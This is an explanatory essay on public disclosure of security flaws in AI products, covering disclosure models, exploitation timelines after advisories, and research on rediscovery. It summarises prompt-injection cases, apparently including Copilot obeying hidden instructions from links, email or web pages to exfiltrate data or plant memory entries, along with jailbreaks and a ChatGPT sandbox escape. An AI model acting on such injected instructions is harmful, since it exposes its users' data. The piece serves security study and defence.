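# Public disclosure of security flaws in AI products: benefits, harms and the commercial motives behind security research

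## What does it mean to disclose a security flaw in an AI product?

Vulnerability disclosure means telling other people about a security flaw in a computer product. Such a flaw, or vulnerability, lets someone make the product do something its owner or user did not permit. The practice developed around operating systems and network software, and it now also covers AI products: chatbots, coding assistants, agents that carry out tasks for a user, model services, and the software that developers use to build or run them.

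The finder is often an outsider. Some are academics or hobbyists, and many work for security firms, which sell security products or services and publish the flaws they find in other companies' products. Usually only the vendor, the company or project that makes the product, can fix the flaw. Users could lose their data but don't know about the flaw. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, part of a guide from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, reduces the situation to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what should I do with this knowledge, and who else needs to know what, and when?

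### The finder's choices

Someone who finds a flaw can keep it secret, and some do so in the hope that attackers will never find it. Vendors sometimes prefer secrecy too, to protect trade secrets or avoid bad press, and a non-disclosure agreement can require it. Little is known about how well this works, because the flaws remain secret.

Or the finder can report the flaw to the vendor and leave it there. The vendor may then fix the flaw and announce it, fix it without a word, or do nothing. (CERT/CC uses "private disclosure" for something narrower, where the vendor warns only its own customers. That is often impractical for widely used or open-source software, because the vendor can't reach everyone who runs it.)

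In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately and suggests a timeline for publication, and the two negotiate it, sometimes through a third party, as CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes. The finder publishes once a fix is out or the agreed deadline has passed, and the agreed silence until then is called the embargo. Many people still speak of "responsible disclosure", by which they tend to mean that the finder sets the timeline and the vendor has to meet it. CERT/CC considers that term too vague. In its view, the responsible goal is to get users a fix, and just telling the vendor may not achieve that.

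Full disclosure means publishing the details of a flaw whether or not a fix exists. Some finders give the vendor no warning, while others send it a report at the same time or shortly before. They argue that publishing lets customers learn how serious the flaw is, defend themselves and press the vendor for a fix.

### How much the finder tells

When to publish and how much to publish are separate decisions, though the usual terms don't clearly separate them. The finder of a flaw can announce only that it exists in a certain product. A fuller notice adds advice on protection, such as which feature to switch off. A still fuller one explains how the flaw works, and the fullest includes working code. The code may be an exploit, which is a usable attack, or a proof of concept, which is a demonstration (often harmless) that the flaw is real.

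A finder can combine any amount of detail with any timing. They may wait most of a year for a fix and then publish everything, or publish on the first day with only a warning and a workaround. CERT/CC uses the term "limited disclosure" for telling users enough to protect themselves while holding back code and technical details. This is meant to slow attackers down until a fix has reached users.

Exploits, or working attack code, have long been the most contentious part of full disclosure. Elias Levy, chief technology officer of the security site SecurityFocus, conceded this in ZDNet UK's *CERT to disclose software flaws* but defended them as often the best way to explain a problem. Other researchers can also use them to confirm that a claim is true.

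The difference between explaining a flaw and publishing a working attack is smaller for AI products than it was for earlier software. An attack on a chatbot may consist of a few sentences of English, so a clear explanation of how it works can give readers most of what they need to reproduce it. Protective advice also reveals information about the flaw. If users are warned to disconnect their email from an assistant, attackers learn where to look.

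### Four kinds of flaw

The word "flaw" covers quite different things in an AI product, and they don't all respond to disclosure in the same way.

- An ordinary software bug is a mistake in conventional code. In early 2026 a code error let Microsoft's Copilot Chat summarise emails that carried a confidential label, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft confirms Copilot bug let its AI read sensitive and confidential emails*.
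- Prompt injection hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that the system acts for an attacker. Fortune (2025) described one case, EchoLeak, in which an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot pull sensitive data out of internal files.
- A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards exist to block. A user might wrap a forbidden request in a piece of fiction, for instance, and get an answer.
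- Some behaviour looks like a flaw to the finder and like normal operation to the vendor. The engineer John Russell published four security issues in Copilot, and Microsoft replied that none of them met its criteria for a vulnerability, as TecnetOne, a technology company, recounted.

An attack can be of more than one kind. SearchLeak, which the security firm Varonis published in June 2026, combined a prompt injection with two conventional web bugs, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*.

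What counts as "intended" behaviour depends on the vendor. Microsoft's bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reports of vulnerabilities, but its AI rewards exclude prompt injections that affect only the attacker and leaks of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a vendor gives its model. Microsoft also doesn't pay for reports of problems with the content of a model's answers, though finders can still submit them under the heading "AI derived harm".

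Older disclosure processes are poorly suited to jailbreaks. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and drew on consultations with 49 experts. It defines a flaw more broadly than most security teams would, as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. It found that even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out where to send a report. Developers often have two or three separate addresses for different kinds of problem, and many jailbreaks end up on social media instead. Some flaws also affect many companies' models at once. The organisations that receive reports don't pass them on by default, so a finder who wants to tell vendors first has to write to each affected company separately.

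### Who installs the fix, and whether there is one

Hosted products run on the vendor's servers. The vendor makes a repair there and every user has it, usually without noticing. Self-hosted products run on users' own machines, and each user has to install the fix. (A coding assistant can be both at once, with a program on the developer's laptop and a model in the vendor's data centre.)

Users of a self-hosted product need to hear about a flaw, or many of them will put off the update. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the NSA and with Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts, advises vendors against silent fixes, which the release notes never mention, because far fewer users install them. But the announcement also reaches attackers, who can target everyone who hasn't updated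 yet.

Users of a hosted product may have nothing to install when a flaw is fixed, so for years cloud companies published nothing about flaws in their services unless customers had to act. Microsoft departed from this practice in June 2024, when it promised to issue a CVE, a public identifier for a known vulnerability, for every critical flaw in its cloud services, even when customers don't need to do anything (Microsoft Security Response Center, *Toward greater transparency*, 2024). It argued that Microsoft and its partners learn from flaws they discuss openly. This is a weaker reason to disclose than the need for an urgent update, but disclosure also lets customers count the critical flaws in a service.

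Flaws also differ in whether they can be fixed completely. Programmers can usually correct an ordinary bug for good. Prompt injection is harder to fix because current AI systems can't separate instructions from the data they are analysing, as TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* explains. A vendor can block one route and leave the underlying weakness in place. According to UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path*, the patch for SearchLeak closed the path that Varonis had documented but left the architecture as it was. On 5 December 2026, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more attacks on Copilot, collectively named ReLeak, which need no click from the victim. Where flaws keep coming back like this, an account of one attack may remain useful to attackers after the vendor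 has blocked it.

### CoSnitch, from report to publication

In December 2025 Varonis, which sells data-security software, told Microsoft about three linked weaknesses in Copilot Personal, the free consumer version of the assistant. The combination, which Varonis named CoSnitch, was part conventional bug and part prompt injection. The company's researchers had found their first lead by questioning Copilot at length about its safeguards. If a user clicked a specially made link, Copilot would run an attacker's instructions in that user's session, with all of the user's access. It could then search any email, calendar or file storage the user had connected and send the results to an outside server. A web page with hidden text could also plant a lasting entry in Copilot's memory of the user.

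The public heard nothing about the flaw for about eight months. On 18 August 2026 Microsoft released its fix and an advisory, the Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-24301 Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10 and told users they didn't need to do anything. It credited Lior Adar of Varonis and two other finders, one a Microsoft employee and one with no stated employer. Varonis published its own account, *CoSnitch* (2026), the same day.

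Varonis mentions no deadline. If it had held Microsoft to 90 days, a common limit, the details would have come out in March 2026, five months before the fix. Users could then have disconnected their email from Copilot, and attackers could have targeted those who didn't. Under the embargo, outsiders could do neither unless they had found the flaw themselves.

Varonis saw no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, but that is weak evidence, because the firm also says the attack leaves almost nothing for security tools to detect. Microsoft runs the servers and is better placed to know. It recorded the flaw as unexploited, without explaining how it had checked.

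Once the fix was live, Varonis published nearly all the details, including a working demonstration. This should not harm Copilot users, since no unpatched copies remain on their machines. But Varonis adds that its questioning technique applies to any agent that people address in ordinary language, and if that is right, Microsoft's fix does not protect other vendors' products. Notebookcheck's *Microsoft Copilot revealed its own flaw, one link read your inbox* (2026) pointed out that, even after the fix, Copilot users could look through its stored memory and delete anything that didn't belong there.

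The account is also an advertisement, ending with an invitation to book a product demonstration or order a free assessment of data risks. It opens by describing a flaw that takes data "from enterprises", though the flaw affected the consumer version of Copilot, as Kantra (2026) made clear the next day in *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data*. Varonis may have been thinking of employees who connect work accounts to a personal assistant, but a hurried reader would still think that Microsoft's business product was at fault.

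### Where deadlines came from

CERT/CC began work in 1988 in response to the first major virus outbreak on the internet, according to O'Reilly's *CERT’s Current Process*. It took in reports of flaws and coordinated their disclosure. According to practitioners' recollections in flyingpenguin's *The Beginning Wasn’t Full-Disclosure*, the Bugtraq mailing list started in 1993 partly because some people in the field thought CERT/CC did this badly. Anyone could post a flaw to Bugtraq for everyone to read. The practitioners also remember an earlier period when people traded flaws in secret, and they credit Bugtraq with ending most of that trade.

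In *Full Disclosure Debate*, Bugtraq's moderator, Aleph One (1999), advised finders to contact the vendor, ask for a reply, and post to the list if none came within one or two weeks. This advice was milder than Bugtraq's reputation as the home of full disclosure suggests. CERT/CC then moved toward fuller disclosure. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, announced on Bugtraq that CERT/CC would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. The policy allowed exceptions, such as for flaws that attackers were already using, and CERT/CC would negotiate other dates with vendors when necessary.

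That compromise gave the vendor a limited time before disclosure. Google's Project Zero team later made 90 days the best-known limit. The CISA guide of July 2026 doesn't specify a number of days, but advises vendors to set out time frames in a public policy and adjust them together with the finder. It also warns that a long embargo doesn't necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the flaw independently, and that an embargo with many members is more likely to leak.

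In the early 2000s, a movement around the website Anti.security.is rejected the settlement and campaigned to stop the publication of security flaws altogether. According to Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, its supporters argued that every published exploit armed unskilled attackers, and they accused security companies of using scare tactics to profit from the resulting attacks.

Both complaints apply to AI products today, and each raises a question that the history doesn't settle. The first is whether the fixes and precautions that result from publishing these flaws outweigh the attacks that publication makes possible. The second is how commercial motives affect the number and accuracy of published reports, since so many of the people who find flaws work for companies that gain customers from the attention.

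## How much does publication help attackers?

Attacker uplift means the extra attacks that publication makes possible. It is hard to measure because nobody can observe how many attacks would have happened without publication. But researchers can observe how soon attacks begin once a flaw is public. In the spring of 2026, the security firm Sysdig recorded this for four pieces of self-hosted AI software, and the first attack on each came within two days of a widely circulated notice.

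### Four attacks in the spring of 2026

These notices, called advisories, describe a flaw, list the affected versions and usually name a version that fixes it. Open-source projects tend to publish theirs on GitHub, where many of them keep their code. GitHub then copies the advisory into a main database, which automatic tools read to warn developers who use the software.

Marimo is a notebook program in which data scientists write and run Python code. Anyone who connected to one of its entry points got a command line on the server without needing a password. LMDeploy, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, runs language and image models on a company's own machines. Langflow is a visual tool for building AI agents, and its flaw let outsiders run their own code on the server. LiteLLM passes requests on to model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and stores the keys used to bill those requests. Its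 flaw let outsiders send their own queries to the database holding those keys.

| Product | Entry in GitHub's main database (2026, UTC) | First recorded attack | Gap | Earlier publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marimo | 8 April, 21:50 | 9 April, 07:31 | 9 h 41 min | None reported |
| LMDeploy | 21 April, 15:04 | 22 April, 03:35 | 12 h 31 min | Project's own notice, 18 April |
| Langflow | 17 March, 20:05 | 18 March, 16:04 | About 20 h | Security firm's article, 10 February |
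| LiteLLM | 24 April, 16:17 | 26 April, 04:24 | 36 h 7 min | Project's own notice, 20 April |

Users rarely install patches this fast. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026) put the median time for an organisation to install a patch at about 20 days. Attackers also exploited Marimo, although it has only about 20,000 stars on GitHub (a rough measure of popularity), compared with Langflow's 145,000. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) concluded that attackers now watch advisories for all kinds of software, however small.

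### LMDeploy, from notice to attack

LMDeploy can answer questions about pictures. A user sends the web address of an image and the server fetches it. The vulnerable versions didn't check where the address led, so an outsider could make the server fetch data from its own private network. On some cloud machines, that data included credentials for the owner's cloud account.

Igor Stepansky, of the firm Orca Security, tested the flaw on 4 February 2026. The maintainers published an advisory on LMDeploy's GitHub page at 15:09 UTC on 18 April. A CVE record appeared in the US National Vulnerability Database on the evening of 20 April, and GitHub's main database included the advisory by the next afternoon. Sysdig then put a vulnerable copy of LMDeploy online as a decoy, and someone attacked it at 03:35 on 22 April.

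The attacker sent ten requests over eight minutes. They first tried to get the cloud credentials, then checked whether the server could contact the outside internet and which other services were running on it. They also tried an administrative command that can interrupt the model's work.

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) gives the delay as 12 hours and 31 minutes from the entry in the main database. Measured from the maintainers' own notice, it was three days and 12 hours. Sysdig did not count from that notice because notices on individual project pages are hard to search, so people see them only if they monitor that project.

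That is a fair measure of how much warning most users had, but a worse one of how fast attackers work, because anyone watching LMDeploy's page had a three-day head start over people relying on the main database. Sysdig's decoy wasn't running yet, so it could not have caught them.

The LiteLLM timing is ambiguous in the same way. The 36 hours are counted from the main database entry, but the project had published its own notice more than five days before the attack. SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* cited that notice and described the attack as coming "days after public disclosure".

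### What a honeypot can and can't measure

A decoy like Sysdig's is called a honeypot. The firm installs the real, unpatched software on servers in several places, leaves them open to the internet and records the incoming traffic. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use these servers, so any attempt to exploit them stands out. The Marimo honeypots had fake cloud keys in a configuration file. The attacker read that file 13 minutes after first connecting and came back more than an hour later to read it again.

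The method gives an exact time for the first attack on the honeypot, but someone may have attacked a real server earlier. It also gives little information about the scale of attacks. In the first 12 hours after the Marimo advisory, one internet address attacked Sysdig's honeypots, while 125 others scanned or probed them without using the flaw. Six addresses attacked the Langflow honeypots within 48 hours, but Sysdig thought four of them probably belonged to one operator and the other two to another. Some visitors may not be criminals. The first Langflow requests ran a harmless command and sent the result to an outside server, which is also how a researcher would check for the flaw.

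Honeypots have no real users, so they can't show whether attacks harmed anyone. In *CVE-2026-42208*, Clark (2026) reports that the LiteLLM attacker directly targeted the three database tables that hold the most valuable secrets. Clark found no sign that the attacker used any stolen key, and wrote that this was "not a confirmed compromise". SecurityWeek nevertheless reported that attackers had exploited the flaw to access the tables, although Clark's evidence supports only an attempt.

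CISA's catalogue of flaws that it has reason to believe attackers are using provides some evidence beyond the honeypots. CISA added the Langflow flaw on 25 March 2026 and, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), the Marimo flaw on 23 April. But CISA's entry in the Marimo record links to Sysdig's report, so that listing may be based partly on the same honeypots.

It is also hard to know whether an attacker learned of the flaw from the advisory. Sysdig deployed its Marimo, LMDeploy and Langflow honeypots after the advisories came out, so they could not record any earlier use of the flaws. The first scanning requests for Langflow carried a label containing the flaw's CVE number, so whoever wrote them was evidently working from the public record. Someone else might still have found the flaw independently, so the label doesn't show how many attacks the advisory added.

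### Did the attackers need published code?

Sysdig reported that no public proof of concept existed for Marimo, LMDeploy or Langflow when the attacks began, and that attackers built working exploits from the advisories alone. The trade press repeated the claim about Langflow, for example in Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Exploit Critical Langflow Bug in Just 20 Hours*. If the claim were right, it would weaken the case for limited disclosure, because withholding proof-of-concept code would have given users less than a day of extra time.

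The advisories are evidence against this. A copy of the Langflow advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), made 11 minutes after publication, already contains a complete working demonstration that had succeeded in all six runs. Sysdig's report, *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), also makes a narrower version of the claim, that nobody had set up a separate GitHub repository for a proof of concept. That may well be true, but the attackers didn't need a separate repository.

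The attackers may also have had much longer than 20 hours. *depthfirst Finds Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow* (Levin, 2026) described the same weakness in the same part of the program on 10 February, five weeks before the advisory. The article, written for the security firm depthfirst, outlined the attack and included a video of it working. Levin wrote as though Langflow had already fixed the problem. Nobody has reported attacks from those five weeks, though Sysdig had not yet set up its Langflow honeypots.

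The LMDeploy advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-6W67-HWM5-92MQ* (2026), contained a sample attack request. In the first request, the attacker named the same model and asked for the same internal address as in the sample.

So neither case is evidence that withholding code is useless, because nobody withheld it. The LiteLLM case is closer to a test, because GitHub's *GHSA-R75F-5X8P-QVMC* (2026) describes the flaw only in a few sentences of prose. The attacker still worked out how to reach the right tables, and Clark thought they had either read LiteLLM's public source code or had help from a language model. This was the slowest of the four attacks, as one would expect if a bare description delays attackers. But the flaw was also trickier to exploit, and the attacker may never have succeeded, so we can't confidently attribute the delay to the advisory's wording.

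In the Marimo case, there was hardly any exploit code to withhold. GitHub's *GHSA-2679-6MX9-H9XC* (2026) names the entry point and explains that it lacks a password check, so an attacker only has to connect to it. A vaguer advisory could have told users to update without naming the entry point. Some attackers would then have had to look for it themselves, but users who couldn't update would not have known what to block.

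Vague wording in an advisory is also less effective for open-source software, because the fix is public. By comparing the old code with the new, a skilled attacker can get a good idea of the flaw, even if the maintainers delay the advisory or leave out details.

Sysdig argues that AI makes this worse because a commercial language model can write an exploit when prompted with an advisory that names the faulty file and the missing check. That is plausible, and it would mean that withholding exploit code protects users less each year. But the evidence from these attacks is thin. Sysdig inferred the use of AI largely from the attackers' speed, and it said the exploration of the Marimo honeypot appeared to be manual. Hanah-Marie Darley of the AI security company Geordie AI told SC Media that quick exploitation was nothing new, and that the LiteLLM attack stood out for its precise targeting.

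### A fix that wasn't there

Langflow's users could not protect themselves by updating, at least not in the ordinary way, so the usual defence of a detailed advisory did not fully apply.

The researcher Aviral Srivastava reported the flaw on 26 February, and the advisory came out 19 days later. The Hacker News reported that a development version contained the fix. Langflow then put out an official release, 1.8.2. Its release notes mentioned a fix for the flaw, and both GitHub's database and the National Vulnerability Database listed the release as safe. But Engelberg and Ouzan tested it for the security firm JFrog and found that the public proof of concept still worked (*Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, 2026).

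They published this on 26 March, nine days after the advisory and eight days after the first recorded attack. No official release contained the fix yet, although on 25 March CISA had given US federal agencies until 8 April to apply it. Users could install an unfinished test version or restrict access to the server, but those who had updated to 1.8.2 thought they were safe and so had no reason to do either.

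Publication probably did more harm here than in the other three cases, since attackers had working code and users had no official release that would stop it. But because the code was public, Engelberg and Ouzan could test the supposed fix and find the mistake. Langflow's maintainers quickly corrected the list of affected versions once they heard. Withholding a proof of concept also makes it harder for outsiders to check the vendor's repair.

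### How often do attacks follow publication?

Four fast attacks aren't enough to show what normally happens, particularly because security firms seldom write about honeypots that nobody attacked. VulnCheck, which sells information about exploited vulnerabilities, keeps a broader list that covers all kinds of software. It adds each flaw when it first finds evidence of exploitation.

In the first six months of the year, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted 495 flaws newly known to have been exploited. For 116 of them (23.43%), the evidence of exploitation dated from the day the CVE was published or earlier. That percentage excludes flaws with no known exploitation. The 495 flaws equalled 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in those six months, down from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023.

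The comparable share was 23.6% in 2024 and 28.96% of 884 exploited flaws in 2025, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), so it rose and then fell. Publication may still have contributed to some of these attacks, because VulnCheck uses the CVE date as a stand-in for when defenders hear of a flaw, and the two can differ. Marimo's flaw, for example, had no CVE number when attackers hit Sysdig's honeypot. VulnCheck's method counts an attack like that as coming before publication, even though it came ten hours after a public advisory.

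The median time from the publication of a CVE to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, but VulnCheck's counts suggest that exploitation did not speed up generally. The share of flaws with evidence of exploitation before publication or within 31 days of it barely changed, from 38% (336 of 884) in 2025 to 39% (191 of 495) in the first half of 2026. The median fell because the share of flaws first exploited two years or more after publication dropped from 26% to 19%.

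One part of the breakdown does fit Sysdig's warnings. Flaws first exploited between one and 31 days after publication rose from 9% of the list to 15%. These are the attacks an advisory is most likely to have prompted.

Other measures give very different speeds. Infosecurity Magazine cited a report by the security firm Rapid7 in which the median time from publication to listing in CISA's catalogue fell from 8.5 days to five. Sysdig cites a median of only hours in 2024 from the Zero Day Clock project, and Clark told SC Media that attackers took 23 days on average in 2025. The measures cover different sets of flaws and measure the time to different events. CISA's catalogue is also far more selective than VulnCheck's list. VulnCheck's honeypots recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, and CISA had listed just 12 of those 61. All of these figures cover only flaws known to have been exploited,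 so they don't measure how likely a newly published flaw is to lead to an attack.

The number of CVEs published in the first half of 2026 was 45% higher than in the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, close to VulnCheck's comparison figures for 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). They evidently had more published flaws than they wanted to use. But attackers often exploit flaws months or years after publication, and VulnCheck warns that the numbers for recent flaws will grow.

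VulnCheck also examined 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI in software of any kind. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is close to the overall rate. AI-assisted discovery had therefore increased the number of public flaws without making each one more likely to be exploited. This is an early result. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) pointed out that the big AI bug-hunting programmes of Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI only started in April and May, so attackers had had little time to use the flaws those programmes found.

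AI products accounted for 28 of the 495 exploited flaws, or just under 6%. VulnCheck's honeypots recorded attacks on ten of the 28. Attackers used two other Langflow flaws to collect credentials, install cryptocurrency-mining programs and try to move on to other machines. CISA had listed neither flaw, so a company that patched only the flaws in CISA's catalogue would have left both open.

### What earlier research found

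Economists and security researchers studied the effect of disclosure well before AI products existed, and some of them had something to compare it with.

*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) used honeypot data to compare attacks on flaws that were secret, public but unpatched, or public and patched. The patched flaws attracted the most attacks on average. When a vendor released a patch for a previously secret flaw, attacks jumped and then declined, whereas a patch for an already public flaw reduced attacks. This fits the idea that attackers learn from the fix, so a vendor who announces a flaw and its patch together should still expect a burst of attacks on people who haven't updated.

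In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitras, then at the antivirus company Symantec, searched records from 11 million computers for malicious files that had exploited flaws before anyone disclosed them. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had exploited in secret for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

Attackers already knew about all 18 flaws before disclosure. Attacks still multiplied afterward, most likely because a method that a few people had used sparingly became available to everyone. The 100,000-fold increase is the top of the range, though, and often starts from a handful of attacks. The study had no matching group of exploited flaws that stayed secret, so it doesn't show how far the attacks would have spread without disclosure.

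Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) is the most direct comparison of disclosure methods. They used alerts from companies' intrusion-detection systems, which watch networks for known attacks, to compare full disclosure with more limited channels. After full disclosure, the first attack tended to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the companies, but the total volume of attacks was about the same. Full disclosure mainly moved attacks earlier, which matters a good deal if users need weeks to install a patch. However, finders chose how to disclose each flaw, and the flaws they published in full may have differed in other ways.

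All three studies concern conventional software that users had to patch themselves. Their results apply best to products like Langflow and LiteLLM, whose flaws were also ordinary bugs.

### When the vendor has already fixed the product

A report on a flaw in a hosted product gives attackers much less to exploit, provided the vendor fixes the flaw before publication. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing connections so that a prompt injection can't easily send a user's data elsewhere. The security firm Check Point found a way around it. ChatGPT can preview web pages inside a conversation, in a sandbox that restricts what they can access. A weakness in how the preview handled pop-up windows let a page escape the sandbox. An attacker could then show the user a fake update or silently take chat messages, and taking them required no click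 in the desktop application.

OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September. The Hacker News published the details 48 days later, on 5 November, in *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). By then the attack should no longer have worked on ChatGPT, whereas every unpatched Langflow server was still vulnerable after the advisory.

The desktop application is a partial exception because part of it runs on the user's computer. If the fix required a new version, some people may still have had the old one in September. Check Point's seven-week delay in publishing gave them time to update, so it was useful even though ChatGPT is mostly a hosted product.

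Attackers can learn from a report on a fixed flaw which part of a product to search for more. About a week before the Check Point article, Parameter Labs had described a different flaw in the same preview feature. That flaw let an attacker take over an account through a shared link if the victim clicked on the preview. Two reports so close together might well lead others to search the same feature. But neither team can have learned where to look from the other's article, because Parameter Labs published first, and OpenAI had already fixed Check Point's flaw by then.

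## Would attackers have found the flaw anyway?

Parameter Labs and Check Point independently searched the same ChatGPT feature and found different flaws. If they had found the same flaw, that would have been rediscovery, which is when a second party independently finds a flaw that someone already knows about.

Much of the dispute over disclosure depends on how often attackers would find a flaw on their own. If they would soon find it, secrecy protects users only briefly, and publication tells attackers little that they wouldn't have learned anyway. But if they would probably never find it, publication gives them a new way to attack. Even a private report can do harm in that case, because attackers eventually learn from the vendor's patch where the flaw was.

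### Rescorla's argument against looking

*Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (Rescorla, 2005) compares two ways a flaw can come to light. In the first, a well-meaning researcher finds it, and the vendor releases a fix and an announcement together. Attackers then learn of the flaw and attack unpatched machines, causing damage C_pub. In the second, an attacker finds the flaw first and uses it in secret until somebody notices, causing damage C_priv. The same public phase follows, so the total damage is C_priv + C_pub.

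A researcher who reports a flaw therefore brings about C_pub for certain. Silence costs nothing unless an attacker finds the flaw too, which has some probability p. Reporting reduces the expected harm only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

p has to be above 50% if secret attacks would do as much damage as public ones, and above 80% if they would do a quarter as much.

Rescorla tried to estimate p from 1,391 flaws in a US government database. If a program contains a limited number of flaws, and people keep removing them, they should find new ones less often as the program ages. A steady rate of discovery would suggest a pool so large that two people searching at random would rarely find the same flaw. He found no clear decline in the rate for any of four operating systems. When he grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the software, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. On the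 reading most favourable to disclosure, half of all flaws would be found within about two and a half years, though the paper elsewhere gives three and a half.

Even on that reading, Rescorla doubted that reporting was worthwhile, because people generally prefer harm later to harm now. If harm a year from now counts 3% less than harm today, an attacker's discovery has to cause about 12% more harm than a researcher's to justify reporting. He thought a difference that large was unlikely, partly because of a claim that secret attacks came to light after about a month. Bilge and Dumitras later found that they stayed secret much longer on average, but the jump in attacks they saw after disclosure supports Rescorla's view that most of the damage occurs in the public phase.

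He limited the argument to new examples of familiar kinds of flaw. In a footnote, he allowed that finding flaws may be worthwhile if the vendor can fix them without revealing them. He considered this generally impossible for open-source software, but vendors of hosted chatbots can do it routinely because outsiders get no patch to study. So his argument is much stronger against announcing a flaw in Langflow than against telling OpenAI about a flaw in ChatGPT.

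### The reply from the data

Thor Lancelot Simon, a critic on a mailing list, told Rescorla that in his experience others were likely to find the same bugs he found. Rescorla (2004) answered that independent rediscovery was an open question and needed more study.

The following year, Andy Ozment of Cambridge University studied this question in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. He used Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, in which Microsoft sometimes credited more than one finder, and checked the finders' own reports and emails to confirm that they had worked separately. Of 182 flaws with a named finder, 14 (7.69%) had at least two independent finders. This is probably an undercount, because it covers only rediscoveries between the first report and the patch, and Microsoft may not have credited everyone.

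Ozment disproved the assumption that rediscovery is rare enough to ignore, but the rest of Rescorla's argument still holds. If the probability of rediscovery (p) is 7.69%, attacks on a secret flaw would have to do more than 12 times as much damage as attacks on a public one before reporting the flaw did more good than harm. The true p must be higher, because attackers can search for years and Ozment's window was usually a few months, but his data can't show how much higher.

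Ozment also questioned whether the supply of flaws is inexhaustible. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* followed the OpenBSD operating system through 7.5 years and 15 versions and found that people reported flaws in its old code less often over time. Shi, Zou and colleagues' *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and found the same improvement in nine years of Firefox. So the supply does shrink in some software, which makes rediscovery more likely and searching more worthwhile. But the OpenBSD decline was in code that had stayed unchanged for years, and young AI products have little such code.

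### Two estimates from 2017

The best-known figures from before AI tools came out in the same year and look hard to reconcile.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, measured how often other people found and disclosed the flaws used by a private collection of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reported that Ablon and Bogart didn't name the supplier and that over half of the flaws were still unknown to the public. For a given stockpile, other people had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws after a year. CyberScoop reported the study's figures as 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years. On average, a flaw lasted 6.9 years before it became public, though a quarter became public within 18 months.

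*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used vendors' records of more than 2,600 flaws in software including Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL. It counted a flaw as rediscovered when two different parties had reported it. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. These figures are from a corrected version of the paper. The first version relied on Chrome's own "duplicate" labels, many of which came from Google's automatic testing software or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

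Part of the gap arises because the studies define rediscovery differently. RAND's figure is a yearly rate, and it counts a flaw as found again only once it is public. RAND's data would not include a flaw that a foreign intelligence service had also found and kept secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that this case worries critics of government secrecy most. Herr and colleagues could count duplicates that only the vendor knew about.

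The studies also examined different kinds of flaws. RAND's came from skilled exploit developers, who may have favoured flaws that others would miss, and the collection was small and possibly unrepresentative. Many people were searching Chrome and Firefox at once, some for bounties. Neither study could observe attackers who kept their discoveries secret.

For a popular AI product with a bug bounty, the higher estimate is probably the better guide. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Ozment had suggested that people tend to find the same flaw at about the same time because they use similar tools and rush to search a new product or to look for a newly discovered kind of flaw. All of this applies to AI products. Microsoft's advisory for CoSnitch, the Copilot flaw, credited two finders besides the one from Varonis, which may be an example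 of rediscovery. But a shared credit doesn't prove that finders worked separately, so Ozment had to email people to check.

### What changed when finders began using AI

Similar tools make it more likely that two people will find the same flaw, and this matters more now that many finders use the same few language models. On 28 April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, an engineer at the Open Infrastructure Foundation, posted *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* to oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. Stanley (2026) described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people searching with language models. He was tempted to assume that anyone could find the same flaws, and to stop handling them in secret. Bachmeyer (2026) replied that maintainers should treat such flaws as already public, because a model that finds a bug for a defender can also find it for an attacker.

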